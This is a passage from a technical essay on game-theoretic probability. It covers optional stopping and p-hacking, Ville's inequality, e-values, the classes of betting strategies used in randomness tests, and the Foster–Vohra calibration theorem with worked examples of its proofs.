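A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 60 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, it is about 0.028. An experimenter who planned 100 tosses and rejects fairness when the p-value is 0.05 or less will wrongly reject a fair coin at most 5% of the time. The guarantee fails if he recalculates the p-value after each toss and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or less. If he is willing to keep tossing indefinitely, he is certain to reject a fair coin eventually, because the count of heads makes wider and wider swings around half the number of tosses, and one of them will be wide enough to bring the p-value down to 0.05.

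Scientists often check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this. They also mention a 2010 study that reported benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. In simulations for *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), repeating a fixed-sample test as data arrived raised the rate of false rejections to as high as 20%.

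Ville's inequality covers every moment at which Skeptic might stop. If he quits at toss 149 because his capital has just reached 20, the 5% bound applies just as it would if he had planned 149 tosses. He can also continue after a disappointing start or switch to another experiment. Shafer points out in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) that a valid p-value for such a search would require a complete plan, including what the researcher would have done if the early results had been different. A bettor needs no such plan, provided he makes each bet before seeing its outcome and risks only the capital he has left from earlier bets.

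The gambler must choose his bet before he sees the outcome. A researcher who runs many betting strategies on the same data and reports only the richest is cheating, and Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking". Unreported failures can also mislead readers. If the coin is fair, an experimenter who waits for a capital of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it. Shafer and colleagues warn that readers who hear only from the experimenters who reached it cannot take that 5% at face value.

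Citing a bettor's peak capital instead of his current capital also exaggerates the evidence against a forecast, though more subtly. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin with about a 63% chance of heads, while a bettor tested the forecast 0.5 using the alternative 0.75. They chose 63% so that the expected growth in the logarithm of his capital was zero. His capital rose above 10¹⁵, fell to around 10⁻¹⁵, and ended at 2.2. By Ville's inequality, so high a peak is very unlikely with a fair coin, but a bettor who kept betting after the peak no longer has that money. They show that he can insure against such a loss by adopting a different strategy from the start, one whose capital is always at least 0.1 × (peak)⁰·⁹, where the peak is the highest capital the original strategy has reached so far. This strategy would have left him with more than 10¹³ at the end.

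### Hypotheses that allow many distributions

So far Skeptic has bet against a single forecast. A scientific hypothesis is often composite: it allows many distributions, as "the chance of heads is at most 0.5" does. An e-value is the observed value of a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the hypothesis allows. The name dates from about 2020, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, although statisticians had used such quantities for most of a century.

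Skeptic's bet on heads gives an e-value for the hypothesis that the chance of heads is at most 0.5. If the chance of heads is θ, each bet multiplies his capital by an average of 1.2θ + 0.8(1 − θ) = 0.8 + 0.4θ, which is at most 1 whenever θ is at most 0.5. A capital of 20 is therefore evidence against all these values of θ together. Under any of them, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, by the same averaging argument that proved Ville's inequality.

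*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) gives a general method for constructing e-values. It starts with an alternative *Q* and finds the distribution closest to *Q* in relative entropy among those in the hypothesis and their weighted averages. When such a distribution exists, the likelihood ratio of *Q* to that distribution is an e-value for the whole hypothesis. In the coin example, the value closest to 0.6 is 0.5, which gives the same bet as before. Researchers can multiply e-values from successive independent studies, even if the results of one study determined whether anyone ran the next.

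Some hypotheses are too broad to test with a single betting game. One example is the hypothesis that the tosses are independent and all have the same chance θ of heads, where θ could be anything. A bet that is at best fair for every θ cannot pay more than its cost on heads, because θ might be close to 1, or on tails, because θ might be close to 0. Skeptic's capital therefore can never grow. He can instead play a separate game against each θ and report the smallest of his capitals. Ramdas and colleagues call the result an e-process. Ville's inequality still applies, because the smallest capital is never more than his capital in the game against the true θ.

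Suppose 20 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. In every game, Skeptic's alternative is that the first toss is fair and each later toss differs from the one before it with probability 0.9. This alternative gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.068. Among the constant chances of heads, 0.5 makes the sequence most probable, at 2⁻²⁰. Skeptic's smallest capital is the ratio of these two probabilities, about 71,000, which is strong evidence against every constant chance.

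### Betting on many alternatives

Skeptic seldom knows which alternative to bet on, but he can divide his capital among several accounts, each with its own strategy, as he did to prove the law of large numbers. If an account starts with a share *w* of his money, his total is always at least *w* times what he would have had by using that strategy with all of it. His total therefore falls short of the best strategy's by at most a constant factor of 1/*w*, where *w* is the share he gave that strategy.

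Suppose he divides his capital equally among nine accounts, which bet as if the chance of heads were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If 60% of the tosses are heads, his total is only about 1.03 after 100 tosses, compared with 7.5 for the bettor who chose 0.6 at the start. His total then grows at nearly the same rate as that bettor's, and it passes 20 near toss 258 instead of toss 149. The delay of 109 tosses is ln 9 divided by the growth rate, and it would be about the same for a target of a million.

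He can also spread his capital evenly over all chances between 0 and 1. Shafer and colleagues give the resulting capital after *k* heads in *n* tosses:

*K*ₙ = 2ⁿ *k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!.

This Skeptic in effect learns from the coin, because the accounts whose probabilities fit the tosses well grow and dominate his betting. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, he bets as if the chance of heads on the next toss were (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Because the best account now starts with an infinitesimal share of his capital, the factor by which he trails it is no longer constant, but it grows only like the square root of *n*. If 60% of the tosses are heads, then after 100 tosses he has about an eighth as much capital as the bettor who chose 0.6, and after 10,000 about an eightieth.

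### What low capital does not show

If the coin lands heads 40 times in 100, the forecast of 0.5 is as far off as it was with 60 heads, but the Skeptic who bets on 0.6 ends with about 0.002. His loss is strong evidence that 0.5 is better than 0.6, but it is no evidence that 0.5 is right. This is because, by the growth formula, he makes money in the long run only if his alternative is closer to the truth, in relative entropy, than the forecast is.

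One of Shafer's examples shows the same thing for a single observation. The forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the bettor's alternative has mean 1. The observed value, 30, is three standard deviations from the forecast's mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Yet the bettor has multiplied his money by only 1.34, because 30 is nearly as surprising under his alternative as under the forecast. A bettor who had chosen a mean of 30 in advance would have multiplied his money by 90. When a bet made without a serious alternative in mind does badly, Shafer advises trying a rather different bet next time.

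Splitting the capital helps only against alternatives that one of the accounts bets on. The Skeptic with nine accounts does as well with 40 heads in 100 tosses as with 60. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, his capital is about 0.14 after 100 tosses, even though the forecasts of 0.5 miss a regular pattern.

### The cost in data

Statisticians often complain that betting tests need too much data. In the coin example, a one-sided fixed-sample test at the 5% level rejects fairness if at least 59 of 100 tosses are heads. With 60 heads, that test rejects at toss 100, but Skeptic's capital doesn't reach 20 until about toss 149.

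The usual measure of this disadvantage is power, the probability of rejecting a hypothesis when a given alternative is true. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, compare tests of whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0, when the true mean is 0.3 and there are 100 observations. The fixed-sample test has a power of 91%. A bettor who knows the true mean and may stop at any time reaches the threshold in 79% of cases. One who has to estimate the mean as he goes along reaches it in only 47%. Holmes and Walker (2026) say in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* that existing methods that allow stopping at any time often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed-sample test.

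One reply is that these comparisons ignore early stopping. A bettor has to plan for a larger sample but often doesn't use all of it. In the experiments in *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), the bettor's average sample was no larger than that of the fixed-sample tests, and sometimes smaller. The advantage is greater when an effect turns out to be larger than expected, because the bettor can stop as soon as he has enough capital, while the fixed-sample experimenter must still collect everything she planned. Early stopping helps little if only 100 observations are available, since the bettor has lower power at that point.

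A stronger reply, from Koning and van Meer, is that the loss of power comes from the choice of bet. For any fixed-sample test, they track the probability that it will end in rejection, given the data so far and assuming the hypothesis is true. For a test at the 5% level, this probability starts at 0.05 and ends at 1 or 0. Divided by 0.05, it is the capital of a bettor who starts with 1 and finishes with 20 if the test rejects and with nothing if it does not. He can stop at any time, and if he continues to the planned end, his bet has exactly the power of the original test. Holmes and Walker stop once this probability passes a threshold that they set by simulation. They report that the maximum sample needs to be only about 2% larger to keep the original power, and that early stopping saves about a quarter of the observations on average when the hypothesis is false.

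A bettor who copies a fixed-sample test risks bankruptcy to get the test's power. If the test does not reject at the planned end, he has lost all his capital, however suggestive the data were. A Kelly bettor with the same data may have capital well short of 20, but he can still bet on the next observation.

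## Which betting strategies the test must include

A Skeptic who splits his capital among several accounts profits only from patterns that at least one account bets on. No infinite sequence of coin tosses can pass a test that includes every possible strategy. As with the lists of thirty daily bets, some strategy always bets correctly on every toss, even if nobody could have identified it beforehand. The standard must therefore specify a class of strategies.

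### Choosing when to bet

The first such class came from Richard von Mises, who in 1919 tried to base probability on sequences he called collectives. Bienvenu and Shen (2009) give his two axioms in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*. For coin tosses, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0, the frequency of 1s must approach a limit, and that limit must stay the same in any infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule. A selection rule decides whether to include each toss by looking only at the tosses before it. It may pick the prime-numbered tosses, or those that come right after heads, but it can't pick just the tosses that are heads. The sequence 010101… satisfies the first axiom but fails the second, because a rule that picks the even-numbered tosses selects only 1s. Von Mises based the second axiom on the experience of thousands of people who had invented systems for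 beating the casino and had all failed in the long run.

He set no limit on the rules at first, so his definition ran into the same trouble. A rule can be just a list of toss numbers, and for any sequence one such list contains exactly the tosses that land heads. In the 1930s Abraham Wald proposed allowing only a countable family of rules, meaning rules that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. A sequence of fair coin tosses violates any one rule with probability 0, and the probability that it violates at least one of countably many rules is also 0, so almost every sequence satisfies them all. In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, a 1955 text translated by Shafer, Ville (2009) reports that Wald justified this limit on the grounds that a deductive theory with finitely many axioms can formulate only countably many rules.

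Ville showed in 1939 that for any countable list of these rules, some sequence satisfies both axioms with limit 1/2 even though the 1s never outnumber the 0s, so the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2 only from below. A fair coin behaves like this for 10,000 tosses with probability about 0.8%, and forever with probability 0.

For a finite list, Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, give a short construction. Before each toss, note which of the rules would select it. The first time a particular combination of rules comes up, write 0, the second time 1, the third time 0, and so on. Every 1 then has an earlier 0 to match it, so the 1s never take the lead. The tosses that any one rule selects are a mixture of alternating sequences, so half of them are 1s. With two rules, "every toss" and "every toss right after a 1", the result is

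0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 …

If the list of rules is infinite, new combinations could keep turning up, each starting with a 0. Lieb and his co-authors therefore add a new rule to the combinations only after the earlier rules have come up often enough.

Bienvenu and Shen describe a betting strategy that beats every such sequence. Call the number of 0s minus the number of 1s the lead. If the lead keeps returning to some lowest level, then from some point on a 0 follows every return, and Skeptic can safely stake everything on it. In the example, the lead is 0 after tosses 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the next toss is always a 0. A selection rule could detect this too. If the list already contains rules that pick the toss after each return, Ville's theorem still supplies a sequence in which the frequency of 1s is 1/2 in every infinite subsequence the rules select. But the lead must then grow without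 bound, even though it becomes negligible relative to the number of tosses. If Skeptic stakes one unit on 0 every time, his winnings equal the lead, so they also grow without bound, and he never drops below his starting capital. Since he doesn't know which case he faces, he uses both strategies, with a separate account for each.

A gambler who only chooses when to bet therefore cannot beat a collective, but one who also varies the amount and the side may (Shafer and Vovk, 2018, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*). William Feller, reviewing one of Ville's first papers, saw no good reason to replace selection rules with martingales. *Roots of Randomness* argues that this objection to von Mises relies on views about the foundations of probability that he did not hold. He defined probability as a limiting frequency, and the limit is the same even if the frequencies approach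 it from one side. As a test of forecasts, though, his rules are too weak, because forecasts of 0.5 can pass them even when Skeptic can get infinitely rich by betting against those forecasts.

### Strategies that a program can carry out

In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed a natural countable class, the selection rules that a computer program can apply. Around 1970 Claus-Peter Schnorr studied the corresponding class of computable martingales, those for which a program can calculate the capital after any run of outcomes to any precision. There are only countably many programs, so almost every sequence of fair-coin tosses withstands all computable martingales. Every sequence that a program can generate fails the test, because a computable strategy can use that program to predict each outcome.

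No computable strategy does as well as every other computable strategy on every sequence. For any computable strategy, a program can calculate each bet and choose the outcome that makes it lose. The resulting sequence is computable, so another computable strategy can predict each outcome and double its capital every round.

A somewhat larger class does contain a best strategy. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf arrived at it in 1966 through sets of probability 0. He counted a sequence as non-random if it belongs to a set that a program can cover with arbitrarily small total probability. Given any positive ε, the program lists opening strings of 0s and 1s whose total probability is at most ε, and every sequence in the set begins with one of them. Schnorr proved that the remaining sequences, called Martin-Löf random, are exactly those that no lower semicomputable martingale can beat.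 A martingale is lower semicomputable if a program produces better and better lower bounds that approach its true capital, but gives no indication of how close they are.

If Skeptic may also throw money away, one strategy in this class, the universal strategy, does as well as any other up to a constant factor. A program can list all the strategies in the class, and the universal strategy gives each of them a fixed share of the starting capital. It can fall behind a strategy with a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰. The resulting delay is long but finite, about 3,400 tosses for the bettor of the previous section who staked 20% on a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

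Schnorr thought that this class was too large. He saw no reason why a program should have to approximate the capital from below but not from above. To place a bet, Skeptic must know how much more capital he would have after heads than after tails. Lower bounds on the two amounts do not determine the difference, so nobody can play the universal strategy, even though it defines a standard. The choice of class also affects which sequences count as random, since Schnorr proved that some sequences that are not Martin-Löf random keep the capital of every computable martingale bounded.

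### Bettors who run out of time

A program can calculate every binary digit of π, so some computable strategy beats a forecaster who announces 0.5 for each of them. A time limit changes this result. Suppose that round *n* concerns the digit in position 2ⁿ, and that Skeptic must bet within *n*³ steps of computation. In round 60 he has 216,000 steps to find a digit whose position is above 10¹⁸, and the known methods for finding a single binary digit take at least roughly as many steps as its position number. He can store a table of early digits, but a finite table yields only a finite profit. The digits are not random, but those computed so far look evenly mixed, so each new one is apparently a 50-50 matter to him.

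Bienvenu and Shen quote a similar observation by von Mises from 1919, that the fifth decimal digits in a table of logarithms look roughly like a collective for the numbers from 1 to 10,000. For larger numbers the regularity becomes obvious, and near 1,000,000 the same fifth digit appears about 23 times in a row.

### Turning a test into a bet

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) builds a standard for forecasts on this idea. The forecasts are for individual cases, such as each patient's chance of surviving for five years. A test takes a case and an outcome and outputs 1 or 0. The outcome is either the real one or one drawn at random with the forecast probability. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test in the class, the probability of outputting 1 differs by at most a small ε between real and drawn outcomes. Suppose half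 the patients are certain to survive, the other half are certain to die, and no fast test can tell the groups apart. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone then passes all the fast tests, as the same forecast apparently does for the distant digits of π.

Every test of this kind is also a bet. Let *A*(*i*, *y*) be the answer for case *i* with outcome *y*, and let Skeptic buy

*s*ᵢ = *A*(*i*, 1) − *A*(*i*, 0)

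tickets at the forecast price *p*ᵢ. He therefore buys one ticket, sells one or does nothing. Since *y* is either 0 or 1, the answer for the real outcome is *A*(*i*, 0) + *s*ᵢ*y*ᵢ. For an outcome drawn from the forecast, the average answer is *A*(*i*, 0) + *s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. The difference is *s*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), which is exactly Skeptic's gain.

Suppose a test outputs 1 if the barometer fell and it then rained. The matching strategy for Skeptic is to buy a rain ticket whenever the barometer falls. Suppose it falls on 40% of days, the forecasts for those days average 0.5, and it rains on 70% of them. The test then outputs 1 on 28% of real days but on only 20% of days with weather drawn from the forecasts. The gap of 0.08 equals Skeptic's average gain per day if he buys one ticket each time. If he buys a number of tickets equal to 4% of his capital each time, the inequality behind the law of large numbers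 guarantees him 20 times his starting capital after about 1,900 days. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) proves the same identity for forecasts made one after another, even if the outcomes are arbitrary.

The stake can also be used to correct the forecasts. Dwork and her co-authors start with a forecast of 1/2 for every case. When the gap on some test exceeds ε, they move each forecast by half the gap times *s*ᵢ, in the direction that would have reduced Skeptic's profit. Each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so with ε = 0.1 the process ends after at most 33 corrections.

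### What a larger class costs

Each correction adds two runs of a test to the forecasting program. The program's size is therefore at most proportional to the size of the tests and to 1/ε², no matter how complicated the process that produces the real outcomes is. Larger tests and tests that can find smaller gaps both need a larger forecaster.

The forecasting program can grow much faster in size if the tests have more access to it. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The bound above applies if the board sees only the sampled patients, their outcomes and their forecasts, which is close to Skeptic's position in the betting game. If the board may also request forecasts for other patients it chooses, each test contains calls to the forecaster, and each correction puts several copies of the old program inside the new one. The program's size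 can then grow exponentially in 1/ε², or doubly exponentially if the board may also read its code.

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. A clique in a social network is a group of people who all know each other. Computer scientists believe that the time needed to count cliques of *k* people rises steeply with *k*, but counting them is easy for someone who can ask about cliques of *k* − 1 people. If the outcomes to be forecast encode such counts, a fast test can check the forecasts for one clique size by querying the forecaster about the next smaller size. To pass all the tests, the forecaster must in effect count the largest cliques, although no single test has to do so. Dwork and her co-authors therefore recommend that auditors of risk-prediction programs at least be allowed to query the programs, since this lets them run much stronger tests with the same computing power.

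If the test includes every computable betting strategy, no forecasting program can pass it on every computable sequence. A second program can run the forecaster and always produce the outcome to which the forecaster gave the lower probability. A bettor who does the same calculation at least doubles his capital each time.

### Is any class the right one?

Computable strategies are arguably the most natural class. They are the same in every ordinary programming language, and they include almost every rule anyone is likely to think of. But some would take longer than the age of the universe to compute a single bet. Requiring strategies to run in polynomial time excludes many of these, but still allows a strategy that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which is 10¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is 10. Other standards allow, for example, only strategies whose stakes vary continuously with the forecast, or only those based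 on a given list of hypotheses.

The choice of strategies can also depend on what the forecasts are for. Shafer holds that users of probability forecasts mainly want calibration, both overall and on occasions when the background information was similar. An average of suitable strategies can test for both, and he regards it as universal for practical purposes. It may miss deviations as subtle as Ville's, but he thinks these may hold little interest. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a casino would want to know if a gambler could win without limit, even slowly.

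For a finite record, how Skeptic divides his capital among strategies matters more than which strategies the test allows. Any fixed list of thirty daily bets is a fast, computable strategy, so a limit on computing power excludes none of the 2³⁰ lists. But if the forecasts are always 0.5 and Skeptic gives every list an equal share, he only gets his money back. To profit from a pattern, he has to give it a larger share beforehand. One way is to give larger shares to strategies with shorter programs, but program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters each share by at most a constant factor, which makes no difference in an infinite game but can decide the result over thirty days.

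## Calibration against an adversary: the Foster–Vohra theorem

Skeptic's simplest strategies depend only on the forecast. For example, he might sell rain tickets whenever Forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. Over a long run, he can profit from such a strategy only if she is miscalibrated. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that she can guarantee calibration whatever the weather, even if she knows no meteorology, provided she chooses her forecasts partly at random.

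### Calibration error

Suppose Forecaster has made *T* forecasts. For each value *p* that she has used, let *n*(*p*) be the number of days on which she announced it and *m*(*p*) the number of those days on which it rained. If her forecasts were right on average, there would be about *p n*(*p*) wet days among them. Foster and Hart call the difference *m*(*p*) − *p n*(*p*) the gap at *p*. The calibration error adds up the sizes of the gaps:

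*E* = Σ |*m*(*p*) − *p n*(*p*)|, summed over all the values *p* she has used.

Here is an example with ten days and three forecast values.

| Forecast *p* | Days *n*(*p*) | Wet days *m*(*p*) | *p n*(*p*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

The error is 1.4, or 0.14 per day. Overall it rained on five days and her forecasts added up to 4.4, a difference of only 0.6. The calibration error is larger because too much rain at one forecast value does not make up for too little at another. In the long run she is calibrated if the error per day tends to 0, so the total error may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than *T*.

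Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change this measure. If half the days are wet and Forecaster always says 0.5, her error is 0. If she adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, no value occurs twice, and her error rises to about *T*/2. To avoid this, the forecasters below mostly choose from a short list of values, called a grid.

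### The bet that exploits a gap

Suppose Forecaster has announced *p* on *n* days and the gap there is *G*. Skeptic bets only on those days. If *G* is positive, he buys ε*K* tickets each time, where *K* is his current capital and ε is at most 1/2, and if it is negative he sells the same number. The inequality behind the law of large numbers gives

ln *K* ≥ ε|*G*| − ε²*n*.

The right-hand side is largest when ε = |*G*|/(2*n*), and then ln *K* is at least *G*²/(4*n*).

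In the first section's example, only four in ten of the "70%" days were wet. Over 200 such days, Forecaster predicts 140 wet days but only 80 occur, so the gap is −60 and Skeptic sells 0.15*K* tickets each time. By the inequality, he ends with at least e⁴·⁵, or about 90, times his starting capital. The actual multiple is about 4,000, because each wet day multiplies his money by 0.955 and each dry day by 1.105.

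He can use the same money to bet at every other forecast value too, because she announces only one value a day. The logarithms of his gains then add up. If he has the best fraction for each value, a calibration error of *E* after *T* days gives him

ln *K* ≥ *E*²/(4*T*).

With the best betting fractions, an error of 0.1 per day therefore lets Skeptic multiply his capital by at least 22,000 after 4,000 days. He can't know those fractions beforehand, but he can divide his capital among accounts that use different ones. If the accounts use a fixed grid of fractions, his capital grows more slowly, but he still becomes infinitely rich if the error per day fails to tend to 0.

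### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid considered a forecaster who begins with a probability distribution over all possible weather and each day announces the conditional probability of rain. He showed that her distribution must assign probability one to her being calibrated. But Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no distribution makes her calibrated for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and Dawid gave another proof the same year.

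The argument applies to any deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose rule turns the past into a single definite forecast. Reality uses her rule to work out today's forecast. If it is below 0.5, Reality makes it rain, and otherwise it keeps the day dry. The same value of *p* therefore always leads to the same outcome. On the days with a given *p* below 0.5, every day adds 1 − *p* to the gap, which is more than 0.5. On the days with a given *p* of 0.5 or above, every day subtracts *p*, which is at least 0.5. Nothing cancels within any one value, so each day adds at least 0.5 to the calibration error, and after *T* days

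*E* ≥ *T*/2.

The forecaster's rule determines the sequence of wet and dry days that defeats it, so someone could write that sequence down before she made her first forecast. Reality therefore does not need to see the forecasts as they come out.

The previous section used the same trick against forecasting programs. The bettor needs to see only the price to at least double his money each day. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

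The result depends on the exact definition of calibration. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) gives the example of a forecaster who says 0.5 on odd days and 0.5 − 1/*n* on each even day *n*. Reality's rule then makes the weather alternate between dry and wet. Since half the days are wet and nearly all her forecasts are very close to 0.5, she would seem well calibrated to anyone who rounded the forecasts to the nearest percentage point. By the standard, strict definition, her error is still about *T*/2. Deterministic forecasters can meet smoother definitions that pool nearby forecasts, but not the standard one.

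### What randomizing changes

Forecaster now chooses a probability for each value on her grid every morning and draws the day's forecast at random from that distribution. Reality may know her procedure, all her earlier draws and even today's probabilities, but it must choose the weather before it learns today's draw. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that, for any ε above 0, she has a procedure that brings her expected calibration error per day below ε after enough days, whatever weather Reality chooses. The expectation is over her random draws.

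Foster and Vohra first released their result as a technical report in 1991 and took seven years to get it into a journal. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several editors rejected it without review because it "cannot be true".

The secrecy condition restricts Forecaster only when the outcome can depend on what she announces. Forecasts don't affect the weather, so she can publish a weather forecast in advance. But when she forecasts an election, a market or an opponent's next move, the people involved may react to her forecast. If they see her draw in time to do so, Oakes's argument applies again.

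### Hart's minimax proof

Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995. It starts with a much easier problem. Suppose Forecaster knows Reality's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day she can calculate the probability of rain given everything so far. She announces the nearest point on a grid of *N* equally spaced values, 1/(2*N*), 3/(2*N*) and so on up to 1 − 1/(2*N*).

Her calibration error now has two sources. The first is rounding, which moves each forecast by at most 1/(2*N*) and so adds at most *T*/(2*N*) over *T* days.

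The second is luck. Take the *n* days on which she announces a particular value. The number of wet days among them will differ from the sum of the true probabilities. Given the past, each day's deviation has an average of 0 and a variance of at most 1/4, and deviations on different days are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is at most *n*/4. The expected size of the sum is therefore at most ½√*n*. Adding up over the grid gives the largest total when she uses all *N* values equally often, *T*/*N* days each:

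*N* × ½√(*T*/*N*) = ½√(*NT*).

Altogether, the expected error is at most

*T*/(2*N*) + ½√(*NT*).

A finer grid makes the first term smaller and the second larger, because fewer days fall at each value and chance errors average out less. The terms are equal when *N* is the cube root of *T*, and their sum is then *T*²ᐟ³. For 1,000 days, this gives ten values, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and an expected error of at most 100, or 0.1 per day. For a million days, it gives a hundred values and an expected error of at most 0.01 per day.

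Forecaster has a good reply to every strategy that Reality might use, but she doesn't know which one it is using. Hart solves this problem with John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which applies to finite games between two players. If one player can secure a certain result on average against each randomized strategy of the other when she knows that strategy, then she also has a single randomized strategy that secures this result against all of them. The forecasting game is finite because the grid and the number of days are finite, so Forecaster has one randomized strategy whose expected error is at most *T*²ᐟ³ against any Reality, including one that bases its choices on her past forecasts.

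The swap is surprising because it would be a fallacy in ordinary reasoning. Hart remarks that every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The swap works here because the players may randomize. In the game of matching pennies, a player who knows which side her opponent will show can always match it. No fixed choice matches every opponent, but if she tosses her coin, she will match any opponent half the time.

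Hart's proof shows only that some way of choosing at random among complete forecasting plans works, without specifying what Forecaster should announce. A complete plan lists a forecast for every possible weather history, so for 1,000 days and ten grid values there are 10 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 plans.

### Foster's two neighbouring forecasts

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a procedure simple enough to follow by hand. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into *m* equal intervals and lets Forecaster announce only their midpoints. Before each forecast, she compares the frequency of rain on the days she announced each midpoint with the interval around that midpoint.

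1. If the frequency at some midpoint lies inside its own interval, or if she has never used that midpoint, she announces it.
2. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring midpoints such that it has rained too often at the lower one and too seldom at the higher one. She chooses between these two at random.

To set the odds, she counts how many wet days lie beyond the edge of each interval. If the excess at the lower midpoint is *e* and the deficit at the higher one is *d*, she announces the lower midpoint with probability *d*/(*d* + *e*) and the higher one with probability *e*/(*d* + *e*).

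Suppose *m* is 5 and the record after 100 days is as follows.

| Midpoint | Interval | Days | Wet days | Frequency | Beyond the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | excess 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | excess 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 6 | 0.2 | deficit 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | deficit 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | deficit 1 |

At 0.3, for example, there have been 10 wet days, 2 more than the 0.4 × 20 = 8 at the upper edge of the interval. No frequency lies in its own interval, so the second rule applies. The record changes from excess to deficit between 0.3 and 0.5, so Forecaster announces 0.3 with probability 6/8 and 0.5 with probability 2/8.

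Such a pair always exists when the first rule fails. The lowest midpoint can't have a deficit, because no frequency is below 0, and the highest can't have an excess. So as the midpoints increase, one with an excess must be followed by one with a deficit.

We can see why Reality cannot exploit her by adding up the squares of the excesses and deficits. The total is now 1 + 4 + 36 + 4 + 1 = 46. The two midpoints share the edge 0.4, so a wet day at either one moves the count by 0.6, and a dry day moves it by 0.4 in the other direction.

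| Weather | If she drew 0.3 | If she drew 0.5 | Expected change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | excess 2 → 2.6, total +2.76 | deficit 6 → 5.4, total −6.84 | +0.36 |
| Dry | excess 2 → 1.6, total −1.44 | deficit 6 → 6.4, total +4.96 | +0.16 |

Whatever Reality chooses, one draw would make the record worse and the other better, and the odds nearly balance the two. The total rises by at most 1 a day on average, so its expected value after *T* days is at most *T*. The excesses and deficits at all *m* midpoints therefore add up to at most √(*mT*) on average. A frequency can also differ from the midpoint of its interval by up to 1/(2*m*), which adds at most *T*/(2*m*) to the error. The trade-off between these two terms is the same as in Hart's proof, and it again gives an error that grows like *T*²ᐟ³.

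Foster's proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. For repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers, the theorem gives the condition under which a player can force the average payoff towards a target set. Here the list consists of the excesses and deficits, and the target set contains every list with no positive entries. Foster says that he and Vohra devised an almost identical procedure in 1991, but that their proof was very long.

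The randomization conceals very little from Reality, who knows that today's forecast will be 0.3 or 0.5 and, with a finer grid, would know all but the last digit. Yet Forecaster cannot announce the weighted average, 0.35 in the example, because that would be a deterministic rule, which is bound to fail, as Mannor and Stoltz (2010) explain in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*.

Forecaster also cannot keep the same grid forever. If her possible forecasts stay at least Δ apart, Reality can repeatedly bring the error per day up to about Δ/4, even though it sees only her probabilities and not her draws. V'yugin proved this in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), using a Skeptic who sells whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and buys otherwise. To make the error per day tend to 0, Mannor and Stoltz have Forecaster restart with a finer grid after 2, 4, 8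 and more days.

The theorem also extends to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, such as a player's forecast of which of several moves an opponent will make. The guarantee weakens as the number of outcomes grows. To cut the error per day to a tenth of its size, Forecaster needs about 1,000 times as many days with two outcomes and about 10,000 times as many with three.

Forecaster can also do without randomness if the judges change the rules slightly. In *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), she announces both neighbouring values, say "0.3 to 0.5". The judges record her forecast as 0.5 if it rains and as 0.3 if it stays dry. Gupta and Ramdas liken this to quoting slightly different prices for buying and selling. She can then keep her error within a fixed tolerance, apart from a per-day remainder that shrinks like 1/*T*. When she randomizes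 and announces a single value, the best possible remainder shrinks only like 1/√*T*.

### How small the error can be

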